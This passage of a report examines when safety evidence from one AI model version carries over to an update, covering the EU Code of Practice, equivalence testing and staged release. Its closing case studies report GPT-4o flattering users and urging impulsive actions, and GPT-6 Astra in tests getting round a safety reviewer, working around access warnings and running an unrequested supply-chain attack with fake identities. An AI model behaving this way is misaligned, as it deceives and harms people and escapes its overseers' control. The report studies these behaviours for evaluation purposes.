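A reference model can also lose its status, for instance because an incident shows that its risks were unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. Six months is long enough in this industry that a developer might replace a model before the deadline. However, the same incident would probably undermine the case for the new model directly, which makes the delay less dangerous. The developer would then have to reassess the new model within a reasonable time and restrict or withdraw it if necessary.

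It is less clear whether a model that qualifies can become the reference for the next one. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment, and Samwald and colleagues write elsewhere in Appendix 2 as if a qualifying model may have skipped parts of it, which suggests that it cannot be a reference. That would be the safer rule, because a developer may disregard a minor increase in capability each time, and these increases can add up across versions, as small changes to a biologic can.

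### Updates that do not count as a new model

Many updates may never need "similarly safe or safer" status. METR's template quotes Commission guidelines under which everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that gives an existing model further post-training has produced a new version of that model, not a new model.

The developer must update its Model Report if such a change materially affects the model's capabilities, its tendencies or what it has access to. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It does not have to repeat the parts of its earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", but the Code contains no test for deciding which parts are. So for further post-training, a developer can carry over its earlier assessment under a vaguer standard than the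 one in Appendix 2.

A developer can still apply Appendix 2's conditions to these updates. When the Code compares models, "model" means a single version. Comparing scores before and after further training would at least give the developer a reason to call the earlier assessment appropriate.

### METR's template and the difficulty of counting claims

Developers who want to claim the status can adapt wording from METR's template. METR does not consider the template state of the art and recommends it only as a way to meet regulatory requirements. The changes between two versions of the template show how easily a company could read too much into Appendix 2.

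In August 2025, the template listed lighter evaluations among the ways a developer could reduce its work on a similarly safe model. In November, METR moved lighter evaluations to the list of things the developer would still do. It also added that the developer would apply its full framework if the comparison stopped holding for any reason, not only if the reference model lost its status. The November version still allows a developer to reduce monitoring after release for risks on which the models are similar. If this means more than withholding access from outside evaluators, it goes further than the Code, which does not exempt the developer from monitoring the model itself.

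Outsiders will find it hard to count how often developers claim the status or to check whether the claims were right. A developer makes its case in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, and a successful claim removes the duty to publish a summary, though companies may still publish one. The AI Office could collect these comparisons and track what happened to the models afterwards. This would start to build the kind of record that regulators now have for biosimilars.

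### How the conditions compare with Q5E's

Appendix 2 and Q5E both require the company to know the reference well, and both leave the size of the acceptable difference to judgement. They differ in several other ways:

| | ICH Q5E | Appendix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences that count | Any difference in either direction, including a large improvement | Those that could materially increase the risk |
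| Link between tests and harm | Existing knowledge must be sufficiently predictive | No separate condition |
| Differences that the tests might miss | A reason to consider further studies | Covered only by the safety margin and by any grounds for suspicion |
| Who judges the comparison | The manufacturer, then a regulator | The developer, which explains its reasoning to the AI Office |

Unlike Q5E, Appendix 2 addresses only whether a particular risk has grown. This is sensible when the developer wants to show that a model is similarly safe or safer, since a model that has become worse at designing pathogens is not a problem. The approach is weaker for loss of control, because a less capable model might misunderstand its instructions more often, and the lower benchmark scores that helped it qualify would not show this.

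The missing link between test results and harm is more serious, because that link is the second step of the inference. Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to have external validity, meaning that results should be a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test. But a developer can satisfy the conditions of Appendix 2 without showing that equal benchmark scores have ever corresponded to equal risk. METR warns in its template that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto a model's capacity for real-world harm.

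The two documents also differ in how they treat weak tests. A drug manufacturer whose tests are too weak to reveal an important difference falls under Q5E's outcome 2 and should consider further work. An AI developer with equally weak tests knows of no difference, so it may satisfy the third condition unless the developer includes a generous safety margin. Developers would have a stronger case if they also had to explain which dangerous differences their tests could have detected.

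### Warnings need less similarity than reassurance

Other parts of the Code rely more on evidence from use, mostly as a source of warnings. When a developer lists the risks a new model might pose, it must consider monitoring findings, serious incidents and near misses involving similar models. A serious incident involving a similar model can also give the developer reason to update its Model Report and repeat the full risk assessment. If the incident suggests that one of the developer's own models poses unacceptable risks, the developer must review its whole safety framework.

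A "similar model" here is one that the developer assumes to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources, based on whatever public or private information the developer has. The developer needs no benchmark comparison or access to the weights, and the model may be a competitor's. A company might therefore have to reconsider its own model because of an incident at another company, even though it could never use that company's good record to obtain a waiver.

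This asymmetry is right, and a simple calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that the new model has a serious fault that further evaluation would catch. Let $C$ be the cost of the evaluation and $H$ the harm that it would prevent if the fault exists. The evaluation is worth doing when

$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

Suppose the harm would cost 100 times as much as the evaluation, so the threshold is 1%. If an older model has helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the new model has the same weakness, that is ample reason to investigate. But if the developer is 90% confident that the new model has no serious fault, it still shouldn't skip the evaluation, because that would require more than 99% confidence. The threshold is the same in both cases, but it is much easier to find reason to put the risk above 1% than below it.

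Applying a warning from one model to another also requires less similarity between them than applying a good safety record. A developer only needs to suspect that both models share one route to the harm to act on an incident, but it has to rule out every new route before relying on an old model's good record. After the Eprex cases, investigators looked for neutralising antibodies in patients taking other versions of epoetin, without first showing that those products had the same defect. It would have been reckless to assume that a new formulation was free of the problem because an older one had been.

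The Code requires a new assessment only when there are reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has materially undermined the case for the model. Without this limit, if every frontier model counted as similar to every other, each incident would lead to reassessments across the industry, and staff might start to treat them as a formality.

A vague test of similarity may produce too few warnings. The developer decides which other models resemble its own, and it has a commercial reason to exclude a competitor's model that has had a serious incident. It may also know little about the incident, because the AI Office must treat companies' reports as confidential. The AI Office can, however, pass relevant information to developers, who must then take it into account. It could also ask a developer to explain in writing why it considered a serious incident with another model irrelevant.

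The Code's definition of a similar model automatically includes safe reference models and the models that developers compare with them. A developer that avoids an external evaluation by claiming its model is similarly safe therefore cannot deny the resemblance when the reference model causes harm.

Good evidence from real use should probably count for more than it does. Monitoring might show, for example, that a model's safeguards had withstood thousands of real attempts to get help with cyberattacks. That evidence would be relevant to a new model with the same safeguards, but none of Appendix 2's conditions gives it positive weight. According to CADE, the AI Office discussed at the July 2026 meeting how information about real use could support systemic risk assessments. Developers can already use such information in their assessments, but they have no agreed way to decide how much it should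 count for the next version.

Warnings about the reference model become rarer once the developer withdraws it, because the Code defines post-market monitoring as ending when a model leaves the market, and with no users there will be few new incidents to report. The successor can still keep its "similarly safe or safer" status, so a year with few new warnings after the reference model's retirement should not reassure anyone.

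## Testing whether two language model versions behave alike

The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer disregard a negligible difference between two models' test scores. It does not specify how large a negligible difference can be, or how many test questions a developer needs to show that the real difference is no larger. Since the 1980s, statisticians who compare drugs have had a standard method for showing that a difference falls within a chosen margin. The method works equally well for the failure rates of language models, provided that the developer chooses the margin before seeing the results.

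### Why finding no significant difference proves little

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot that gives health information fails to recommend urgent care in 2% of the conversations where a user describes a medical emergency. The developer trains the model further to make its replies shorter, and wants to know whether the new version fails about as often.

The developer gives each version 500 emergency prompts. The old version fails on 10 and the new one on 15. A conventional test finds no significant difference (p = 0.31). But the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 2.6, so the failure rate may have dropped slightly or more than doubled.

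A conventional test assumes that the two versions behave the same, and the developer rejects that assumption only if the data would be unlikely under it. Small tests rarely produce such data. If regulators accepted "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence, a developer could therefore improve its chance of passing by testing less.

AI developers often claim that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such published claims and found that none had set a numerical margin in advance. Singh also reanalysed 1,707 comparisons from public test records, using a margin of 2 percentage points. About 71% of them showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. The models in these comparisons may well have been equivalent, but the tests were too small to show it.

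### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer starts from the assumption that the versions differ by at least the equivalence margin, and has to collect enough evidence to reject it. The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the failure rates of the old and new versions and $m$ is the margin, the two hypotheses to reject are

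$$H_1: p_1 - p_0 \le -m \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_2: p_1 - p_0 \ge m.$$

Under the first hypothesis the new version is better by at least the margin, and under the second it is worse by at least the margin. Let $\hat d$ be the observed difference and $s$ its standard error. The developer can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level if

$$\frac{\hat d + m}{s} > 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\hat d - m}{s} < -1.645.$$

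This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between $-m$ and $m$. Running two tests does not raise the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence above 5%, because at most one of the hypotheses can be true and the developer must reject both.

Suppose the chatbot's developer sets a margin of 0.5 percentage points and accepts a 5% risk of error on each side. It also wants a 90% chance of passing if the two versions are in fact equally good. It then needs

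$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.645+1.645)^2}{m^2} = \frac{2(0.02)(0.98)(3.29)^2}{0.005^2} \approx 17{,}000$$

prompts for each version. The first 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The second comes from the 90% power, because bad luck could make the new version look either too good or too bad, and so the 10% risk of failing splits into two risks of 5%.

If the old version fails on 340 of the 17,000 prompts and the new one on 357, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates runs from −0.15 to 0.35 percentage points, and the new version passes. If the new version fails on 391, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.56 points, and it does not pass. A conventional test would not show a significant difference in the second case (p = 0.06), so the developer could not claim that the versions differ or that they are equivalent.

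The number of prompts needed rises quickly as the margin shrinks. Halving the margin to 0.25 points would take about 68,000 prompts per version. A small real difference between the versions also raises the number. If the new version truly fails 2.2% of the time, the developer needs about 39,000 prompts to have a 90% chance of showing that the difference is below 0.5 points. A developer that only has to rule out deterioration, as under the EU Code, can drop the first hypothesis and needs only about 13,400.

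Giving both versions the same prompts can further reduce the number of prompts needed. The uncertainty then comes only from prompts on which one version fails and the other does not. If these make up 1% of the total, about 4,300 prompts are enough. Singh found that such comparisons typically needed about a quarter as many questions as those that treated the two sets of results as unrelated.

Singh's published sample sizes are too small. Singh gives the power as 80% when the versions are equally good, but the formula accounts for chance error in only one direction, so the true power is about 60%. A developer would need about 39% more questions to reach 80%.

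Testing many behaviours also makes it more likely that two identical versions will fail at least one test. If a developer tests 20 unrelated behaviours with 90% power each, identical versions have only a 12% chance of passing all 20. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 31,000 prompts per version for each behaviour, with the failure rate and margin above. A developer might be tempted to drop the behaviours that fail, which is a good reason to publish the list beforehand.

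### Choosing the margin

Sample size can be calculated, but the equivalence margin has to come from a judgement about harm. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to show that eight high-scoring models were equivalent. The justification was that 5 points is small compared with the 30 to 48 points separating these models from another group. That is reasonable for choosing between models, but for safety evidence the gap to a worse model is irrelevant. The margin should depend on how many people a given increase in harmful responses would hurt.

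A default margin can be just as misleading. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), which is about replacing survey respondents with models, gives 0.01 as a typical margin for responses scored from 0 to 1. For the health chatbot, that margin would allow the failure rate to rise from 2% to 3%.

Some researchers report the smallest margin that their data would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the results exclusion bounds, which rule out effects above a certain size, rather than declarations of equivalence. The distinction matters because any comparison passes if the researcher can choose the margin after seeing the data.

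### A trial of the method on safety tests

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied TOST to safety tests with a margin of 2 points, fixed before collecting the data. It compared the same six models in different set-ups rather than successive versions of a model, so it is a useful trial of the method but not evidence about how much updates change behaviour.

Gringras tested each model in four set-ups and scored about 60,000 replies on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, when to refuse a request, and sycophancy (giving users the opinion they want to hear). In one set-up, the model received the question directly. The other three used scaffolds, which are programs that organise several calls to a model. The first scaffold, ReAct, let the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. The second had another copy of the model criticise the first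 copy's answer. The third, map-reduce, split the question into parts and combined the results.

Four of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct questioning (three scaffolds on four benchmarks) met the 2-point margin for equivalence. ReAct was equivalent to direct questioning on bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, and the critic scaffold was equivalent on refusals. Some of the other eight comparisons showed real differences. For example, the critic scaffold raised truthfulness scores by 4.1 points, and map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 points.

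When Gringras combined all the benchmarks and models, both ReAct and the critic scaffold were equivalent to direct questioning. ReAct lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from 0.30 to 1.19. The decline was statistically significant, but a conventional significance test alone could not have shown that it was too small to matter by the chosen standard.

The combined result for the critic scaffold is of little use to anyone running a particular model, because the effect varied between models. With the critic, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each scored 3.9 points lower, while Llama 4 scored 3.8 points higher. The models differed even more with map-reduce on the sycophancy test, where the average effect was only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. So an equivalence claim needs to cover the specific model and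 behaviour that the old evidence is about.

Gringras also found that models scored 5 to 20 points higher on open-ended versions of the questions than on multiple-choice versions in three of the safety benchmarks. Part of this gap comes from scoring the two formats differently. Even so, a developer could show that two model versions score within 2 points of each other on a multiple-choice test and still know little about how they compare in conversation.

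### Equal averages can hide changed answers

Two versions can have the same failure rate but fail on different questions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) measured these differences, which it called "flips", in compressed models. Compression usually changed a model's accuracy by 2% or less, but often changed at least 5% of its answers, and in one case 13.6%. In the records Singh reanalysed, the share of questions that moved between right and wrong was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but got different questions right in 128 of them. In the most extreme case, a compressed model failed 17% of a test's questions that the original had got right, and got right another 17% that the original had failed.

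Flips matter for safety because some failures are more harmful than others. Suppose the old health chatbot fails on 20 of 1,000 emergencies, mostly broken wrists, and the new one fails on 20 different ones, mostly heart attacks. The failure rate would be the same, but far more people would die. The developer's incident reports would also become less useful, since they describe situations where the old version failed.

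Some differences between versions appear only when a tester alters the question. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, describe a tool that alters questions in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding extra spaces, and checks whether a model's answer stays the same. They tried it on four successive versions of small text classifiers, which are much simpler than a chatbot. After one round of retraining, accuracy on a reading task rose from 46% to 73%. But among 7,513 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of answers that stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

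Across the three updates, Hossain and colleagues flagged 16 declines of this kind, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under their rules. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, produced the most, and only one followed compression of the weights. Their tool compares each version with the last accepted one, so it would also need a fixed reference to catch gradual drift.

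A developer also has to separate changes caused by the update from ordinary noise. The same weights can give different answers after the developer restarts the server or groups users' requests differently. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes earlier work that counted only the changed answers beyond this background level. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, measured similar variation by giving models the same 50 approve-or-decline cases three times. Fewer than 1% of the answers differed from a model's usual decision on a case.

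By contrast, when the researchers compared two older models with the hosting company's recommended replacements, the decision changed in 19 of the 50 cases for one pair and 32 for the other. Those figures probably overstate the effect of replacing the model, because the newer models were also allowed longer answers and had a different reasoning setting. The researchers also made the comparison only after seeing the data. But the noise they measured was too small to explain the difference.

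Reynolds recommends reporting the average size of the change on each question alongside the net change, where gains can cancel losses. He adds that no test of this kind shows a difference when both versions share a serious failure. A new version can therefore be equivalent to the old one and still be dangerous.

### Testing whether two models are identical

A tester can compare everything two models write instead of choosing particular behaviours. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test for people who use a model through another company's service and want to know whether it is the model the company advertises.

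The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy, then measures how often replies match position by position. If two replies from the same source match more often than two replies from different sources, the sources probably differ. The tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

With about 10 replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as compression with a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues used it on 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 of them gave different distributions of replies from the weights Meta had released. They also found that training a model further on computer code changed how it continued Wikipedia passages. This makes it harder to carry evidence over, because it suggests that a developer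 cannot assume further training affects only the subject of the training.

Later methods are cheaper or look at other kinds of output:

- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to a single token (a word or part of one). They can detect one step of further training at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods.
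- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost undecided, since a tiny change in the weights can tip the answer.
- *AgentProv* (2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job and records which it picks.
- A test described in *DiFR* (2025) takes one reply from the service and checks how it ranks among about 100 from a trusted copy.

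All of these tests start from the assumption that the two models are the same, so passing does not prove that they are equivalent. At 77.4% power, the first test would miss a typical change more than a fifth of the time. Failing does not show that the difference matters to users either, because a test that can detect a single training step will flag almost any update.

Such tests are therefore best suited to serving and hardware changes, where the developer expects no difference and any alarm is worth investigating. They reveal little about a model that its developer has deliberately retrained. Gao and colleagues show how to use their measure to estimate the distance between models, and a developer could set a margin on that distance. But the developer would need to know how much harm a given distance could allow, and the measure can be zero even when the models differ.

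### How much harm a small difference allows

For devices with simple outputs, the risks of harm from two versions can differ by no more than the share of cases in which their outputs differ. A chatbot rarely writes the same reply twice, so its versions have to be compared by how probable each reply is.

Let $x$ be a situation in which someone uses the chatbot, drawn from real use, and let $y$ be the conversation that results. Version $i$ produces $y$ with probability $P_i(y \mid x)$, and the conversation leads to serious harm with probability $h(x,y)$. The overall rate of harm is

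$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y P_i(y \mid x)\,h(x,y)\Big],$$

and the difference between the versions is

$$R_1 - R_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \big(P_1(y \mid x)-P_0(y \mid x)\big)\,h(x,y)\Big].$$

Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the worst case is that every conversation the update makes more likely is certain to cause harm, and every conversation it makes less likely is harmless. The inner sum then equals half the total of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which mathematicians call the total variation distance. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ on average over real use, then

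$$|R_1 - R_0| \le \varepsilon.$$

The result depends on one assumption, that the same conversation would be equally likely to cause harm whichever version produced it. If that holds, the result covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

This bound is far too loose for rare harms. Suppose the old health chatbot caused 2 serious harms per million conversations, and the developer shows that $\varepsilon$ is no more than 0.1%. That is 1,000 per million, so the new version could cause up to 1,002 serious harms per million conversations, about 500 times as many as before. To guarantee that the rate no more than doubles, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at most 0.0002%.

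Even a total variation distance of 0.1% is an extremely demanding standard for whole conversations, because small differences accumulate over a reply. If the distance were 0.1% at each token, it could reach 39% over 500 tokens. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the distance one token at a time in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of tokens for which the model's first choice changed was close to the distance, with a median ratio of 1.05.

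The worst case is unlikely. For example, an update that makes replies shorter will mostly change harmless things. But this judgement rests on a belief about how behaviour leads to harm, which the developer cannot get from the distance between the models.

The developer could try to measure the harm directly instead. With the same formula as before, a rate of 2 per million and a margin of 2 per million, it would need about 11 million conversations with each version:

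$$n = \frac{2(0.000002)(3.29)^2}{(0.000002)^2} \approx 10.8 \text{ million}.$$

Even if the old version's record were long enough to establish its rate exactly, the new one would need 5.4 million. A margin of 2 per million is also generous, since it allows the rate to double. The developer could not run this test before release, because it requires real people to come to harm. If both versions had the old rate, about 22 people in each group would be seriously harmed.

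### What a known cause of harm makes possible

The developer can do much better if it knows how the harm happens. Suppose that it has investigated every serious incident with the old version and traced them all to missed emergencies. In each million conversations, 1,000 users describe an emergency. The chatbot fails to recommend urgent care to 20 of them, and two of those 20 come to serious harm. The overall rate is then

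$$R = q f c + u,$$

where $q$ is the share of conversations that describe an emergency (0.1%), $f$ is the failure rate (2%), $c$ is the share of failures that lead to serious harm (10%), and $u$ is the rate of harm from all other causes, which for the old version appears to be zero.

If the new version passes the first equivalence test, which uses 17,000 prompts, its failure rate is probably no more than 2.5%, and missed emergencies should cause no more than 2.5 serious harms per million conversations. To show the same thing by counting harms, the developer would need a margin of 0.5 per million and about 173 million conversations with each version.

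This works only if the prompts resemble real emergencies and the other terms stay the same. The share $c$ could rise if the new version writes more confidently, because more users may believe it when it wrongly tells them not to worry. If $c$ doubled to 20%, missed emergencies could cause up to 5 harms per million even though the chatbot had passed its test.

The test also gives no information about $u$. The new version might have started recommending a dangerous home remedy to people who have no emergency. Similarly, the blood levels that the makers of Eprex measured were irrelevant to a harm that came from the syringe.

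Evidence about a rare harm therefore carries over to the new version only if the developer knows which measured behaviours are linked to that harm. Incident reports from the old version are the best evidence of these links, so investigating the cause of each incident is more useful for assessing the next version than counting incidents. If the cause of a harm is unknown, the developer has only the bound above, which is too loose to help, and whatever it learns from use of the new version.

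### Staged release as a bridging study

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, compares the results with the old version's, and releases it to more users if nothing has gone wrong. This is the closest counterpart to a bridging study, because it uses a limited amount of new evidence to test whether the old evidence still applies.

The comparison is most reliable if the developer assigns users to the two versions at random and runs both at the same time. Rates of misbehaviour can shift even during the life of one release, as OpenAI found with its own models. A developer that compared this month's results for the new version with last month's for the old one could therefore mistake a change in users or system prompts for an effect of the update. Data from real use also has an advantage over test results if a model behaves differently when it detects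 a test.

A small first stage can rule out the worst cases the bound allows. At 1,002 serious harms per million conversations, 10,000 conversations would produce about ten, and the developer would almost certainly notice. At 20 per million, ten times the old rate, the same stage would produce none 82% of the time, and a stage of 100,000 conversations would produce none 14% of the time. So the developer should use the early stages to look for behaviours it knows lead to harm, which are more common than the harm itself. In the health example, missed emergencies are ten times as common as serious injuries.

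Each stage also has to last long enough for harms to appear. A staged release that reaches everyone within two weeks cannot reveal a harm that takes months to develop, however many people take part. Staged release is also a poor way to study deliberate misuse, because few of the first users may be attackers and a single successful attack might be catastrophic.

Reynolds wants both testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and argues that neither can replace the other. In his view, letting a high-stakes system cause harm in order to find out whether it is safe merely shifts the burden of uncertainty. Unlike participants in a bridging study, who have agreed to take part, chatbot users may not know that they have received a new version. He suggests a "shadow phase" in which the new version runs beside ordinary work but nobody acts on its output. For a health chatbot, the old version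 could keep answering users for a while as clinicians review what the new one would have said. The review would reveal emergencies that the new version missed before those mistakes could harm anyone, but it would not show how users would have reacted.

The developer has to keep the old version running throughout the comparison. Ku and Siddiqui report a median of 16.45 months between release and retirement for 22 models from three companies, which leaves time for a staged release if the developer plans one. An outside investigator who wants to repeat the comparison two years later may no longer have access to the old version.

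### Which parts of an old evaluation can be reused

Reynolds argues that developers and their customers do not have to start evaluation again after an update. He describes an evaluation as a chain of claims, each extending some observations to new cases, and calls a claim "projectible" if that extension is justified. Only claims whose subject, conditions or assumptions are changed by the update need to be re-examined. In his view, an evaluator can often reuse the definition of the task, the rules for choosing cases, the correct answers, the scoring method and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. Claims about the model's output need new evidence whenever the model changes materially.

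Reynolds's main example is a hypothetical law firm that uses an AI system to draft research memos, which lawyers then check. The firm tests the system on 200 requests about whether a clause in an employment contract is enforceable. One memo still contains a serious defect after review, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate of such memos is below 2.35%, within its limit of 3%. The result supports using that system for that type of request. Reynolds classes the claim as unresolved for a later build of the model, because the firm has no observations of that build.

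If the firm now receives an update, it can reuse its rules for choosing requests and, as long as the law has not changed, its lists of the legal authorities each memo should cite. Two lawyers prepared those lists independently before seeing any output from the system, so the new model cannot have affected them. Reusing the rules and lists saves a lot of expert time, but the firm should add new requests in case someone has tuned the system to the old ones.

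The scoring method is less safe to reuse than Reynolds suggests. A scorer that works well on one model's mistakes may miss another's. Suppose an AI judge catches 95% of the old health chatbot's missed emergencies but only 70% of the new one's, because the new version's replies sound more reassuring. If the judge reports a 2% failure rate for both versions, the true rate has risen from 2.1% to 2.9%, which exceeds the margin of 0.5 points. Gringras found that replacing an AI judge with a simple keyword search would have altered four of five findings about refusals, so the choice of scorer can affect the result more than the difference under study. Before reusing a scorer, an evaluator should have people check a sample of its verdicts on the new version.

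Evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow needs a similar qualification. The firm's lawyers may follow the same review procedure after the update but catch fewer errors if the new model makes different kinds of mistake, as Reynolds points out for comparisons between systems. Evidence about a component that comes after the model therefore depends on whether the model still makes the same kinds of mistake. Evidence about a component that comes before it, such as a filter that screens users' requests, does not have this problem and can usually carry over.

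Reynolds leaves open what counts as a material change to the model, and equivalence testing can help answer that. If the firm runs its old requests through both builds and shows that each type of defect is about as common as before, it has new evidence about the output and a reason to think the lawyers' review will work as it did. With only 200 requests, it could not show this to within half a percentage point. Even if neither build produced a given type of defect in 200 memos, the rate for each could still be as high as 1.5%. That might be acceptable for legal research that a lawyer will check, but it would be far too high for a fault that could kill someone.

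## Model updates that changed behaviour in ways that mattered

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with an updated version. The update had done well in the company's tests, and people who tried it early liked it. On 28 April, OpenAI started to withdraw it because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's two published accounts are unusually useful because they describe both the checks the update passed and the one that was missing.

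### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also reports that the model endorsed harmful ideas.

OpenAI had expected the April update to GPT-4o to make a subtle difference. The company made the update by further post-training existing weights, and it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. In the last stage of post-training, the model writes answers, the developer scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory.

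Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

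Before releasing the combined model, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly concerned malicious users seeking harmful help, and a flattering chatbot can also give bad advice to people who mean no harm. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The users who received the new version seemed to like it.

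The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A larger sample would not have fixed this weakness. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model does well in both training and the test. Q5E recommends measuring an important attribute by methods that rest on different principles, so that they don't all miss the same problem.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive numbers more weight than the testers' unease and treated users' approval as a reason to release the update. Under Q5E, a marked improvement is a reason to ask whether the product is still comparable.

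OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it knew about the risk. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process. The makers of Eprex, by contrast, had no reason to measure the cause of harm that they missed.

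### How OpenAI found and withdrew the update

The new version reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI found the fault quickly because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and flattery is easy to notice in ordinary conversation. It could also undo the change because it still had the old version ready to run.

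Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. These problems could block a release even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' judgement, and even if users liked the model. OpenAI also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some versions early. It had not announced this update beforehand, but it planned to announce future updates, including small ones, along with their known limitations.

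One of OpenAI's lessons was that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. The same flattering reply can do more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone polishing a poem. A behaviour can therefore become more or less harmful without any model update, and old safety evidence can lose some of its value.

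### Two tests of the same behaviour that disagreed

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was a much larger change. The company altered even the mix of data used for pre-training, so Astra was presumably a newly pre-trained model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and concludes that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it more often acts as its developer and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the same models on something else and found that one serious kind of misbehaviour had become more common:

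| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked forbidden infrastructure planted near a very hard hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, under the usual confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
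| Completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The AISI figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI gave each model a difficult hacking exercise in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. In some runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other programs depend on. It created fake identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, completed no such attacks.

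The rate depends heavily on the set-up. OpenAI had published an earlier AISI count of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, the count fell to 2 in 500. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. But when an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes took that as approval.

The third and fifth rows of the table are hard to reconcile. In both tests, a model faces a very difficult hacking problem and can attack something it has no permission to touch. In OpenAI's test, Astra no longer did this at all, but in AISI's it did so more than four times as often as Sol. A developer therefore cannot treat "stays within its authorised scope" as a single attribute measured by one test. Averaging the two results would be worse, because the large fall would hide the rise.

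Many of OpenAI's comparisons are also built in a way that favours the newer model. The company made its jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) from attacks designed to succeed against earlier models, and it notes that those models were therefore bound to do worse. Suppose two versions each fail on 2% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer builds a test from 100 prompts on which the old version failed, the old version will fail all 100 and the new one about two, although they are equally safe. This objection is weaker for the first two rows, because OpenAI wrote those tests after it finished training Astra.

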